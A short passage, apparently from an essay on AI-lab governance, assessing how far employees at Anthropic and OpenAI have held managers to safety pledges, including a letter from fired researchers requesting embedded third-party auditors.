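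Nearly every successful step has had management's approval. Amodei announced Anthropic's pledge himself, and Altman matched it. When staff and managers disagreed about a bill on annual audits in 2024, the governor vetoed it, which was the result OpenAI wanted. The letter from the three fired researchers is harder to classify, because OpenAI's managers agreed with its recommendations but dismissed its writers. The company then signed agreements that gave evaluators less than Altman had promised, so the letter had at most a partial effect in holding managers to their pledge.

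Employees have done best at making specific requests, though very few have made them. The fired researchers asked for embedded third-party auditors and tied the request to a promise that set the level of access. They did not ask for evaluators to be able to hold back a model. They made the request after losing their jobs, when they could no longer threaten to resign or help an evaluator from the inside.
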